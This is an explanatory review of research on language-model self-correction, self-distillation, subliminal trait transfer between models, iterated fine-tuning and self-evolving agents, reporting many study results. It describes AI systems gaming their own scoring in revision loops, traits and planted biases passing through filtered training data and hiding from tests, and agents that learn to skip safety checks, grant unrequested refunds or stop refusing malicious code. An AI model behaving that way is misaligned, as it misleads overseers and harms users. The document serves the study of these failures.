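Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separated a model's ability to keep correct answers from its ability to fix wrong ones, which a single accuracy figure combines. In the two-rate model, these are 1 − b and r. The researchers prompted each model to revise by asking the question again. The last column below shows the accuracy at which repeated revision would settle, predicted by applying the formula r/(r + b) to their measurements for grade-school math.

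| Model | First answer | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | After one revision | Predicted long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% | 84.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo starts with 936 of 1,000 answers correct. One round of revision breaks about 30 of these and fixes about 15 of the other 64. The formula predicts that accuracy falls to 89.3% after five rounds. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, starts with more wrong answers to fix, and its accuracy improves. The two models start 23 points apart and would end within 4 points of each other.

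These predictions assume constant rates. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the rates were nearly constant for Llama 3 8B when the prompt stayed the same.

The prompt can considerably change how often a model fixes wrong answers and keeps correct ones. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors, it fixed slightly more of its wrong math answers (47.9%) but kept only 77.7% of the correct ones. This lowered its predicted long-run accuracy from 84.4% to 68.2%, below that of its first attempt. A developer who asks for stricter criticism could therefore cause repeated revision to lower accuracy instead of raising it.

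### Errors in a model's own text

A model may fail to fix an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it never starts to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

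Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, so a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not do so without that cue.

The 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A self-critique loop also differs from the main experiment because it includes an explicit request for a review, which may have somewhat the same effect as the word "Wait."

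### Reasoning models and newer tests

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Their training data contains many solutions that go wrong and then recover. If a model already corrects itself before it answers, a separate round of criticism has less to fix.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found results consistent with this in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using their benchmark, CorrectBench. They compared 11 correction methods on commonsense, math and programming questions, with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on grade-school math from 86.5% to 91.7%, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. The GPQA gain is hard to interpret because the starting score was below the 25% or so expected from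 guessing, given that the questions normally have four options. That low score may partly reflect a problem with the first prompt or with how the researchers read the answers.

Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain only marginally from revising their own answers. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training drew on one. But QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved considerably on most datasets, so small gains may depend more on a high starting score than on the type of model.

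Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. One revision improved the average result across models on every benchmark, but the gains varied greatly by task. The rates below come from the shares of answers that changed in each direction:

| Model and task | First answer | After one revision | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Predicted long run |
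|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% | Near 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3.5% | 25% | 88% |

In the logic task, the model must find true or false values that satisfy a formula. Finding them is hard, but the model can check them by substituting them into the formula. Multiple-choice answers often can't be checked this way, and on those questions Claude Haiku 4.5 broke slightly more answers than it fixed. Stav and colleagues measured only one revision, so the long-run figures are predictions.

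*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from law, math, the humanities and other fields, with an initial answer and up to four revisions. An answer counted as a success only if it met every item on a checklist. When the models revised on their own, their success rates hardly changed: GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%.

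The models mostly failed to find what was wrong with their answers. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without saying which items it had missed, its final score was 75.8%, compared with 94.7% when they identified the missed items. The checklist also reveals part of what a good answer contains, so these gains overstate the benefit of only pointing out an error.

Some reasoning models still get worse when they revise their answers. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined over repeated revisions, apparently because mistakes in earlier drafts influenced later ones. *Contextual Drag* tested this model because it was among those most affected by errors in their context. Across the newer results, self-correction more often leads to small gains or no change than to lower accuracy, although none of these models is among today's strongest.

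### Scores that rise without better work

A loop can also change its output in a consistent direction while accuracy stays the same. The paper *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines self-bias, the average difference between the score a model gives its own work and the score the work deserves. Six models translated sentences into English from four languages, including Yoruba and Armenian, and revised their translations for ten rounds. Scores ranged from −25 to 0 (a perfect translation), and the loop kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score.

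One Yoruba sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes. In its translation, GPT-4 wrote that rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions changed some wording, including "At this point" to "Presently," but kept this error. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

A graduate student rated samples of 50 Yoruba translations from three of the models, before the first revision and after the tenth. GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations showed no measurable improvement, but they became more fluent by an automatic measure, which could make the remaining errors harder for a reader to notice.

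Part of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge. If the revisions are no better than the original and the scores contain random errors, the loop keeps whichever version got the luckiest score. With a typical scoring error of 3 points, the top-scoring version out of 11 equally good ones would be overrated by nearly 5 points on average. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, selection without revision raised Llama 2 7B's self-bias from 8.8 points on single translations to 20.9 when it picked the best of 32.

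Selection causes new scoring errors to accumulate. The loop may also amplify an existing bias, because the models overrated another system's translations after paraphrasing them in their own style. If each revision brings a text closer to that style, the model's preference for that style could have a growing effect. The experiment had no planted bias or control run, so it can't show how much each process contributed.

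In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both revise and judge 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three people rated each version using the same criteria as the model. The model's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The loop accepted every revision, so selection of high-scoring revisions can't explain the inflated scores.

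Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one version of an essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. Hiding the history from the judge may therefore help, but it does not fully solve the problem, because the models in the translation study saw only the latest round and still overrated their work.

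GPT-4 showed less inflation in the essay test, and larger Llama 2 models had less self-bias in the translation test, so stronger models may be less prone to both problems. More recent evidence is limited. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), an AI system revised advice on growing rice for ten rounds. Crop scientists' average rating rose from 3.68 to 4.91 by the third round, then fell to 2.64, below the original advice's rating. Language models' ratings rose from 4.78 to 6.21 by the fourth round, then fell to 5.18, still above the original's.

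That result resembles the earlier findings, but it covers only one task and does not show that the system's own judgment caused the decline. The newer accuracy studies did not compare models' scores of their own work with human ratings from round to round, so it is unknown whether self-bias still grows this way in current reasoning models.

### Loops with an outside signal

Some loops use information from outside the model, such as a compiler error, a test result or a proof checker's output. The loop can then stop revising an answer once it passes, which lowers b. With a perfect check, b would be zero, and the formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would rise from 93.6% to about 98.4% after five rounds of math revisions, instead of falling to 89.3%.

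Imperfect outside information can help too. Tie and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise its answers to three difficult sets of questions using two methods. When the model relied on its own knowledge, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its correct ones wrong. When it consulted outside sources, those rates were 47.1% and 4.5%. The predicted long-run accuracy is about 84% with the model's own knowledge and 91% with outside sources.

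These signals differ in how much they cover. A compiler checks whether a program follows the rules of the programming language, but not whether it does what the user wants. Tests cover only the cases someone wrote. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof, but doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user meant to prove. The loop depends on the model's judgment for anything these signals don't cover.

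When no outside feedback is available, a model can answer the question several times from scratch and choose the most common answer. Each attempt is separate, so a mistake in one doesn't influence the others. Huang and colleagues found that choosing among nine answers this way raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on math problems from 76.7% to 88.2%. A debate among copies of the model, which also used nine answers, reached 83.0%.

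### After the session ends

Self-critique does not change a model's parameters, so a new conversation starts with the same model. Any history that distorted its judgment is gone unless the system saved it. But a revised essay or program can remain in use, and the model may treat it as the reference in a later repair. An agent can also store a mistaken criticism as a lesson for future tasks.

Training can make the change more permanent. In self-rewarding, a model generates several answers, scores them and learns from those it rated highest. Xu and colleagues' selection experiment imitated the generation and scoring but left out the training. The more answers a model had to choose from, the more it overrated the ones it would have learned from.

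## Models trained on their own outputs

Developers train models on their own answers because this is cheap and doesn't require a stronger teacher model. The training often makes a model more accurate, but it can also cause unintended changes in its behavior.

### How the training works

In its simplest form, self-distillation has four steps:

1. Train a model on labeled examples, such as photos with the names of the objects in them.
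2. Run the trained model on the same examples and record its predictions.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model with those predictions in place of the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new model.

With language models, the teacher is often the same model with more information. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the student writes an answer to a question, and the teacher is a copy of the model that also has the worked solution in its context. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next piece of text. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns to answer without the solution roughly as the teacher does with it.

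In self-critique training, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, and developers then train it on the results. They can fine-tune the model on the revised answers alone, so that it imitates them, or use preference training, commonly direct preference optimization (DPO), to make each revision more probable relative to the original. Both approaches rely on the model's own judgment of what counts as an improvement, so if the criticism was wrong, the model learns the miscorrection.

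### Why repeated rounds simplify a model

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out what happens when the four-step loop runs many times. They analyzed models that fit a curve to data under a penalty for complexity, which keeps the curve from following every random bump. Such a curve is a sum of simple patterns, or components. Each component has a strength d, which is high for patterns that the penalty hardly affects. Every round of training multiplies the component by

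d/(d + c)

where c is the weight of the penalty. This factor is always below 1, so all components shrink, and the weak ones shrink fastest. With a fixed penalty of c = 1, two components with strengths of 10 and 1 develop as follows:

| Rounds | Strength 10 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.001 |

After one round, about twice as much of the strong component remains as of the weak one, and after five rounds, about twenty times as much.

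The fixed penalty is a simplification. In the paper, the model trained in each round must match its targets to within a set tolerance, and the penalty that achieves this rises as the predictions shrink. The predictions therefore shrink faster with each round, until the model predicts zero for every input.

Random errors in the labels often end up in the weak components, so the first few rounds can improve a model. But a weak component can also be a real pattern that is rare or intricate, and the loop removes that too. When Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly self-distilled image classifiers, accuracy on new images first rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. The theory covers only a simple class of models that very wide neural networks resemble, so the numbers in the table do not apply to language models.

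Each round of self-distillation removes a little more from the model, so the changes accumulate even if nobody has planted a fault. As in Rule 4 of Deming's funnel experiment, the latest output becomes the next target. But the marble in that experiment wanders at random, while self-distillation always moves toward a simpler model.

### Correct answers that teach a worse habit

Filtering out wrong answers before training does not prevent this kind of change. Kim and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve 100 math problems with and without the full solution in its context. The model used words such as "wait," "maybe" and "hmm" about 183 times per answer without the solution and about 9 times with it. Its answers were also a seventh as long when it had the solution.

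The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own answers, all of them correct. They tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and on the easier MATH500:

| Training data | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

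A model that has the solution doesn't need to check its work. The student learned this confident style but had to solve new problems without having the solution. A validator that compares final answers with the answer key would have passed all 800 examples.

The two sets of answers also differed greatly in length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of expressing doubt. A second study by the same group comes closer to doing so. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to reason without expressing uncertainty, then trained each on 800 of the correct answers it wrote this way. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.3% (4 problems) to 6.7% (2 problems), which could easily be chance. But all five models got worse, and the strongest fell from 80.0% (24 problems) to 43.3% (13 problems).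 This study did not include models trained on their ordinary answers, but the first study suggests that such training does little harm.

The lost habit of questioning steps that have no visible error can catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. When the reasoning models in the second study did this, on average only about a quarter of their doubts concerned reasoning that was actually wrong, so an engineer could easily mistake the habit for clutter.

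The effect of self-distillation depends on the task. In chemistry, it shortened answers and quickly raised scores. Kim and colleagues think a confident style works when the problems resemble one another and fails when a test requires something new. Self-distillation did less harm in math when the teacher was given only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning that led to it.

### Wrong examples in the teacher's context

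Although correct solutions can do this much damage, wrong ones had little effect in one test. In *UniSD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by self-distillation on 2,000 multiple-choice science questions, with a solved example in the teacher's context. For 5% to 20% of the questions, they replaced the answer shown to the teacher with a wrong one. Their two most robust variants stayed within 0.8 percentage points of their accuracy with clean examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.2 points when its training data included the wrong answers.

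One reason is that the student writes its own answer instead of copying the wrong one, and the teacher only adjusts the probabilities. Both variants also score the student's text several more times, each time with different solved examples in the teacher's context. Training gives less weight to the pieces of text where these scores differ.

The result is good evidence that self-distillation can tolerate scattered errors. It is weaker evidence about drift, because Jin and colleagues trained only one round at each level of corruption and measured only accuracy. A check based on disagreement also can't detect an error that appears in every version of the teacher, and a repair loop is most likely to pass on errors of this kind.

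A slowly changing teacher also seems to help. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues updated the teacher at different speeds as the student learned. Accuracy on the science questions was 80.4% with the fastest updates and 82.6% with slow ones. A teacher that never changed did almost as well as the best setting. Kim and colleagues also got better math results with a fixed teacher than with a changing one. Both findings fit the funnel model, in which a fixed reference limits the error.

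### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader could have noticed that Kim and colleagues' training answers lacked expressions of doubt, but in subliminal learning, the training data contain nothing that a reader would connect with the trait. Cloud and colleagues named the effect in 2025. In their best-known experiment, as recounted in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student chose the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

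Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model filtered out any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. When the sentences were insulting to dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect varied by animal, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

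Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, summarized in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. If the student takes a small enough training step toward the teacher's outputs, on any data, the step cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the loss that the teacher's training reduced.

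A toy model shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is u + v, and the numbers it writes depend only on u. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both parameters equally, say to 1.5, for a preference of 3. A student that copies the teacher's numbers has to raise its own u to 1.5, which gives it a preference of 1.5, although owls never appear in its training data. In a model with different connections, u might not affect the preference for owls, and copying the numbers would then leave that preference unchanged.

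### The dispute over what transfer requires

The theorem covers only models with the same starting parameters, and Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, instructing the teacher to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) in a roughly constant direction, and the student learned a similar shift. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, so a shift that represents "owl" in one model may represent nothing in another.

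Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also concluded in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the signal relies on accidental features of a particular model. When they added the same random noise to the parameters of teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If the numbers carried the trait through real associations, the noise should have weakened the transfer.

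Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the requirement directly, using small models that differed in known ways. They counted how many students preferred the target animal more than every student in a control group:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
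| Starting parameters, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures, so a shared starting point is not necessary, though it makes the effect much stronger. The theorem covers only models with a shared starting point, so this result does not contradict it. The medians leave out the students that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than the table shows.

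The second dispute is over whether subliminal learning depends on low-rank training, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and called it an artifact of low-rank training. Blank and colleagues also found it only under low-rank training. Tang and colleagues have since produced it while training every parameter of a 160-million-parameter model. Low-rank training is therefore not always required, though it may still matter for larger models.

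In a repair loop, the teacher is usually an earlier version of the same model, and transfer is strongest in that case. Filtering the training data for signs of a fault may therefore not keep the fault out of the next version.

### Ten generations of number sequences

All these experiments trained a student only once. Vo and colleagues repeated the training to see whether a trait persists from one model to the next. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples each, until the models named an owl in every answer about animals. Each of these teachers then responded to 30,000 requests to continue a sequence of numbers. The researchers kept only responses made of digits and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. That student then generated the numbers used to train the next one, and so on for ten generations.

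They gave every model the same 20 questions about animals, three times each. They also measured how far its activations had shifted from the original model's, in the direction in which owl training had shifted the teachers of the other two lineages. The table gives this internal shift as a fraction of the teacher's:

| Model | Answers that mention an owl | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 1 |
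| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| Generation 10 without the default system prompt | 0% | 0.26 to 0.29 |

The trait decayed slowly. It fell most in the first step, probably because that was the only step in which the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. Each generation kept on average 86% of the previous one's rate of owl answers between generations 1 and 5, and 93% between generations 5 and 10. The original model mentioned an owl in none of 300 answers, so the amplification factor after ten generations is about 0.21. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would vanish or settle at a low level.

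The last row of the table is more troubling. Every generation had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that software places before a conversation. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the generation-10 models mentioned no owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted on every question. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers without the prompt, so removing it does not by itself suppress the trait.

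The researchers then added a generation-10 model's shift to the activations of the original model. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, averaged over the three lineages, even without the system prompt. Shifts from control lineages had no such effect. The later models therefore still had the trait, but it had become tied to the context in which they were trained. A test with a different system prompt could miss a fault that is still there. Measuring the internal shift would reveal the fault, but this particular measurement requires the original teachers, which an auditor might not have.

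These three lineages are favorable cases for transmission. Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers because a large share of their responses passed the filter. Among eight teachers trained the same way, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few responses passed and the trait did not reach the students. The experiment also covers only one harmless trait, one model and low-rank training.

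### When a trait grows

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. Unlike Vo and colleagues, they trained each model on text that could openly express the trait. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

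| Training in each cycle | Starting point of each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the last model's chat answers | Original model | The trait mostly decayed or held |
| Imitate the last model's documents | Original model | The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Prefer the last model's answers to the original model's | Last model | The trait grew under a wide range of settings |
| Prefer the last model's answers to the original model's | Original model | The trait mostly did not grow |

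When a trait did grow through imitation, small changes to the setup could stop it. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples but faded when it trained on 26, and none of ten reruns with different random numbers reproduced the growth. In a similar case with flattery, five of ten reruns did. Growth through imitation also tended to ruin the text. The most optimistic model eventually wrote little but lucky emojis, which any user would notice.

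Preference training repeated from one model to the next is the clearest example of amplification in this line of research. Each cycle starts with the model produced by the last one and moves it further from the original. The models' sentences became much shorter, but their answers stayed fairly coherent, so users might not notice the change. Starting each cycle from the original model instead prevented nearly all of the amplification, because the changes could no longer accumulate.

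Roe and colleagues labeled the newest model's answers as preferred, to imitate users who always like the latest version. Real users would probably object to an extreme trait at some point. But a company that keeps updating a model on user feedback could produce a milder version of this effect. Flattery is a likely candidate because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Training on self-critique could have a similar effect if the model's judgment consistently favors one style, although Roe and colleagues did not test this.

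A bias can also grow in a single step. In an experiment in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model with a planted bias gave biased answers 69.4% of the time, and its student did so 76.9% of the time.

### The original model's own leanings

The traits in these lineages were foreign to the original model, and a bias that the model already has may behave differently. According to Roe and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2024) studied this with a mathematical model of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one's outputs. Ren's group proved that biases in the learners' starting assumptions are certain to grow, and confirmed this in an experiment on language models' bias toward answers of a certain length.

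Suppose every copy of a model starts out leaning 60 to 40 toward long answers over short ones, and gets one hint about which style its predecessor used. The hint is right 55% of the time. Even if it points to short answers, the odds still favor long ones by about 55 to 45. A copy that adopts the likelier style will therefore always write long answers, which turns a 60% leaning into 100%. If the hint were right 80% of the time, the copy would follow it.

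Planted traits mostly fade while some existing biases grow, perhaps because the lineage moves toward what the original model already favored. This explanation also fits another of Roe and colleagues' results. The trait held steady when each model trained on 250 or 1,000 examples from its predecessor, because the larger sets gave more evidence of how the predecessor behaved. Larger training sets therefore make models copy a fault more faithfully, but don't by themselves enlarge it.

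### Model collapse and real data

Repeated training can also make a model's outputs worse and less varied overall, which researchers call model collapse. One cause is that each model learns from a limited sample. Suppose 1% of genuine answers mention a rare exception to a rule, and each model trains on 100 answers from the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the exception is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the next model then never mentions it, no later model can learn it from its predecessor. These losses accumulate, like the loss of weak components in Mobahi and colleagues' theory, and they affect correct behavior as much as faults.

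Collapse can limit amplification, as with the emojis, but it is an undesirable safeguard. A better remedy is to keep real data in the training set. Roe and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Dohmatob and colleagues, as showing that mixing real with generated data can prevent collapse.

Real data should also slow the growth of a trait. Suppose training on generated data alone multiplies a trait by g in each round, and real data without the trait make up a share m of the training set. If the real data dilute the trait in proportion to their share, each round multiplies it by

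(1 − m)g

With g = 1.1 and no real data, the trait grows 2.6-fold in ten rounds. If a fifth of the data is real, the growth factor per round is 0.88, and the trait shrinks to 28% of its original size after ten rounds. Any share above about 9% would turn growth into decay. Actual models may not follow this proportion. Roe and colleagues did not test mixing with real data, although they suggest adding training on a fixed, curated dataset to the preference loop.

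The real data must also come from outside the lineage. Text from the internet increasingly includes the output of language models, some of which may be earlier versions of the model being trained. A developer who collects such text as real data could reintroduce the trait the data were supposed to dilute.

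## Agents that rewrite their own memory, instructions and tools

Many agents use stored notes to learn from their failures:

1. The agent finishes a task and receives feedback, such as an error message, a test result or a customer's rating.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short lesson about what worked or went wrong.
3. The software stores the lesson.
4. When a new task arrives, the software looks for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the model's context.
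5. The agent acts with these lessons in view, and the result becomes material for new lessons.

Suppose a payment to a shop fails because a bank's server is briefly overloaded. The shop's agent switches off the address check and tries again. The payment succeeds only because the server has recovered, but the agent stores the lesson that switching off the address check fixes failed payments. If the shop has 50 such failures a week, the agent could skip the check each time, and most of the retries would succeed and seem to confirm the lesson. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents tend to imitate the past experiences they retrieve, which spreads any errors in those experiences to new tasks.

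### Four routes to misevolution

Shao and colleagues tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, a problem they call misevolution. The study covered changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the fixed sequence of steps it follows).

The model experiments used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from running the code. Across four models, the average share of safe answers to 400 harmful requests fell from 66% to 60% after this training. The two coding models had refused just under a third of requests for malicious code before training, but refused only 0.6% and 5% afterward. Safety declined gradually in tests run every ten steps over 200 training steps, which is consistent with changes accumulating.

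In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarized the strategies that had worked. The model refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code without these summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. But the prompt with the summaries also included an instruction to use them to complete the current task, while the original prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. This extra instruction may explain part of the drop in refusals.

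The agent that offered unrequested refunds learned to do so in a simulation of 100 customer conversations. Its behavior on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This looks like amplification, since one rewarded mistake affected many later decisions. However, the rating prompt printed in the paper is for a sales scenario, and it gives high scores only to a salesperson who lies. If the refund simulation used a similar prompt, its customers were designed to reward bad behavior.

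Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories by hand, each with three past successes and three failures, and gave them to seven leading models. The models never acted unsafely without the histories, but did so in about 72% of cases with them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. These tests show that agents follow a biased history, but not how often they would build one themselves.

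In the tool experiment, eight models first did a harmless task for which they might create a reusable tool, such as a program that unpacks archives. They then got a similar task in which a flaw could do damage, for example because unpacking the archive might write files outside its folder. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these the stored tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Shao and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it is unclear how much reusing tools added to the risk.

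In the workflow experiment, software searched for 20 rounds for a sequence of steps that would improve an agent's coding. The winning workflow wrote three answers, then combined them or chose among them. The agent's refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the last step favored detailed answers. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always chose another answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three answers were refusals. That would happen 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. But real refusals are not independent, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so this effect may explain only part of the fall.

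Shao and colleagues then tried simple remedies. They gave one self-trained model extra safety training, told the coding agent to treat its memories only as references, and told the workflow's last step to pay attention to safety:

| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Malicious coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
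| Workflow | Malicious coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The safety training recovered almost three quarters of a small loss, while the two prompts recovered only about a quarter of much larger losses. A prompt helped more in a separate test, where researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B rejected 7% of these projects at first and 69% when told to check whether they were safe.

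All these loops aimed to improve performance, not to repair faults. The only corruption the researchers planted was the hidden malicious code, and they did not follow it through later cycles. The results therefore show that self-improvement can have harmful side effects, but they don't give an amplification factor.

### Lessons from harmless tasks

A study from April 2026 comes close to a replication of the memory results and adds a control that the original lacked. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect lessons only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. To check whether a longer prompt was the cause, they also removed the lessons and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests:

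| Model and setting | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, web | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

All seven models tested became less safe. The rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high. The lessons described how to get things done but not when to refuse, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act.

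Part of the increase occurred because the agents became more capable, not necessarily because they became more willing to do harm. In the household tests, the researchers examined cases where lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so it could complete a task it would otherwise have failed.

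When agents also faced harmful tasks and stored their refusals, the rate of harmful actions rose much less. But they completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

Other experiments suggest that the exact content of a lesson often matters little. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered what agents remembered. Replacing detailed records of past attempts with irrelevant ones made agents do much worse on most tasks. But corrupting short written lessons, or replacing them with strings of symbols, usually changed performance little. This held even for a system that stored only lessons, although removing its lessons section did lower performance.

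A wrong lesson may therefore do less damage than its wording suggests. The finding also exposes a gap in the safety study's control, which removed the whole lessons section instead of filling it with nonsense. The control rules out prompt length as the cause, but it can't show whether the agents responded to the lessons' content or just to the presence of a section about past successes. The corruption experiments don't settle this either, because they measured task success, not safety.

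### Planted memories

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed misleading entries into an agent's memory and ran three rounds of related tasks, storing the agent's response after each round. In half the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized safe but inconvenient answers.

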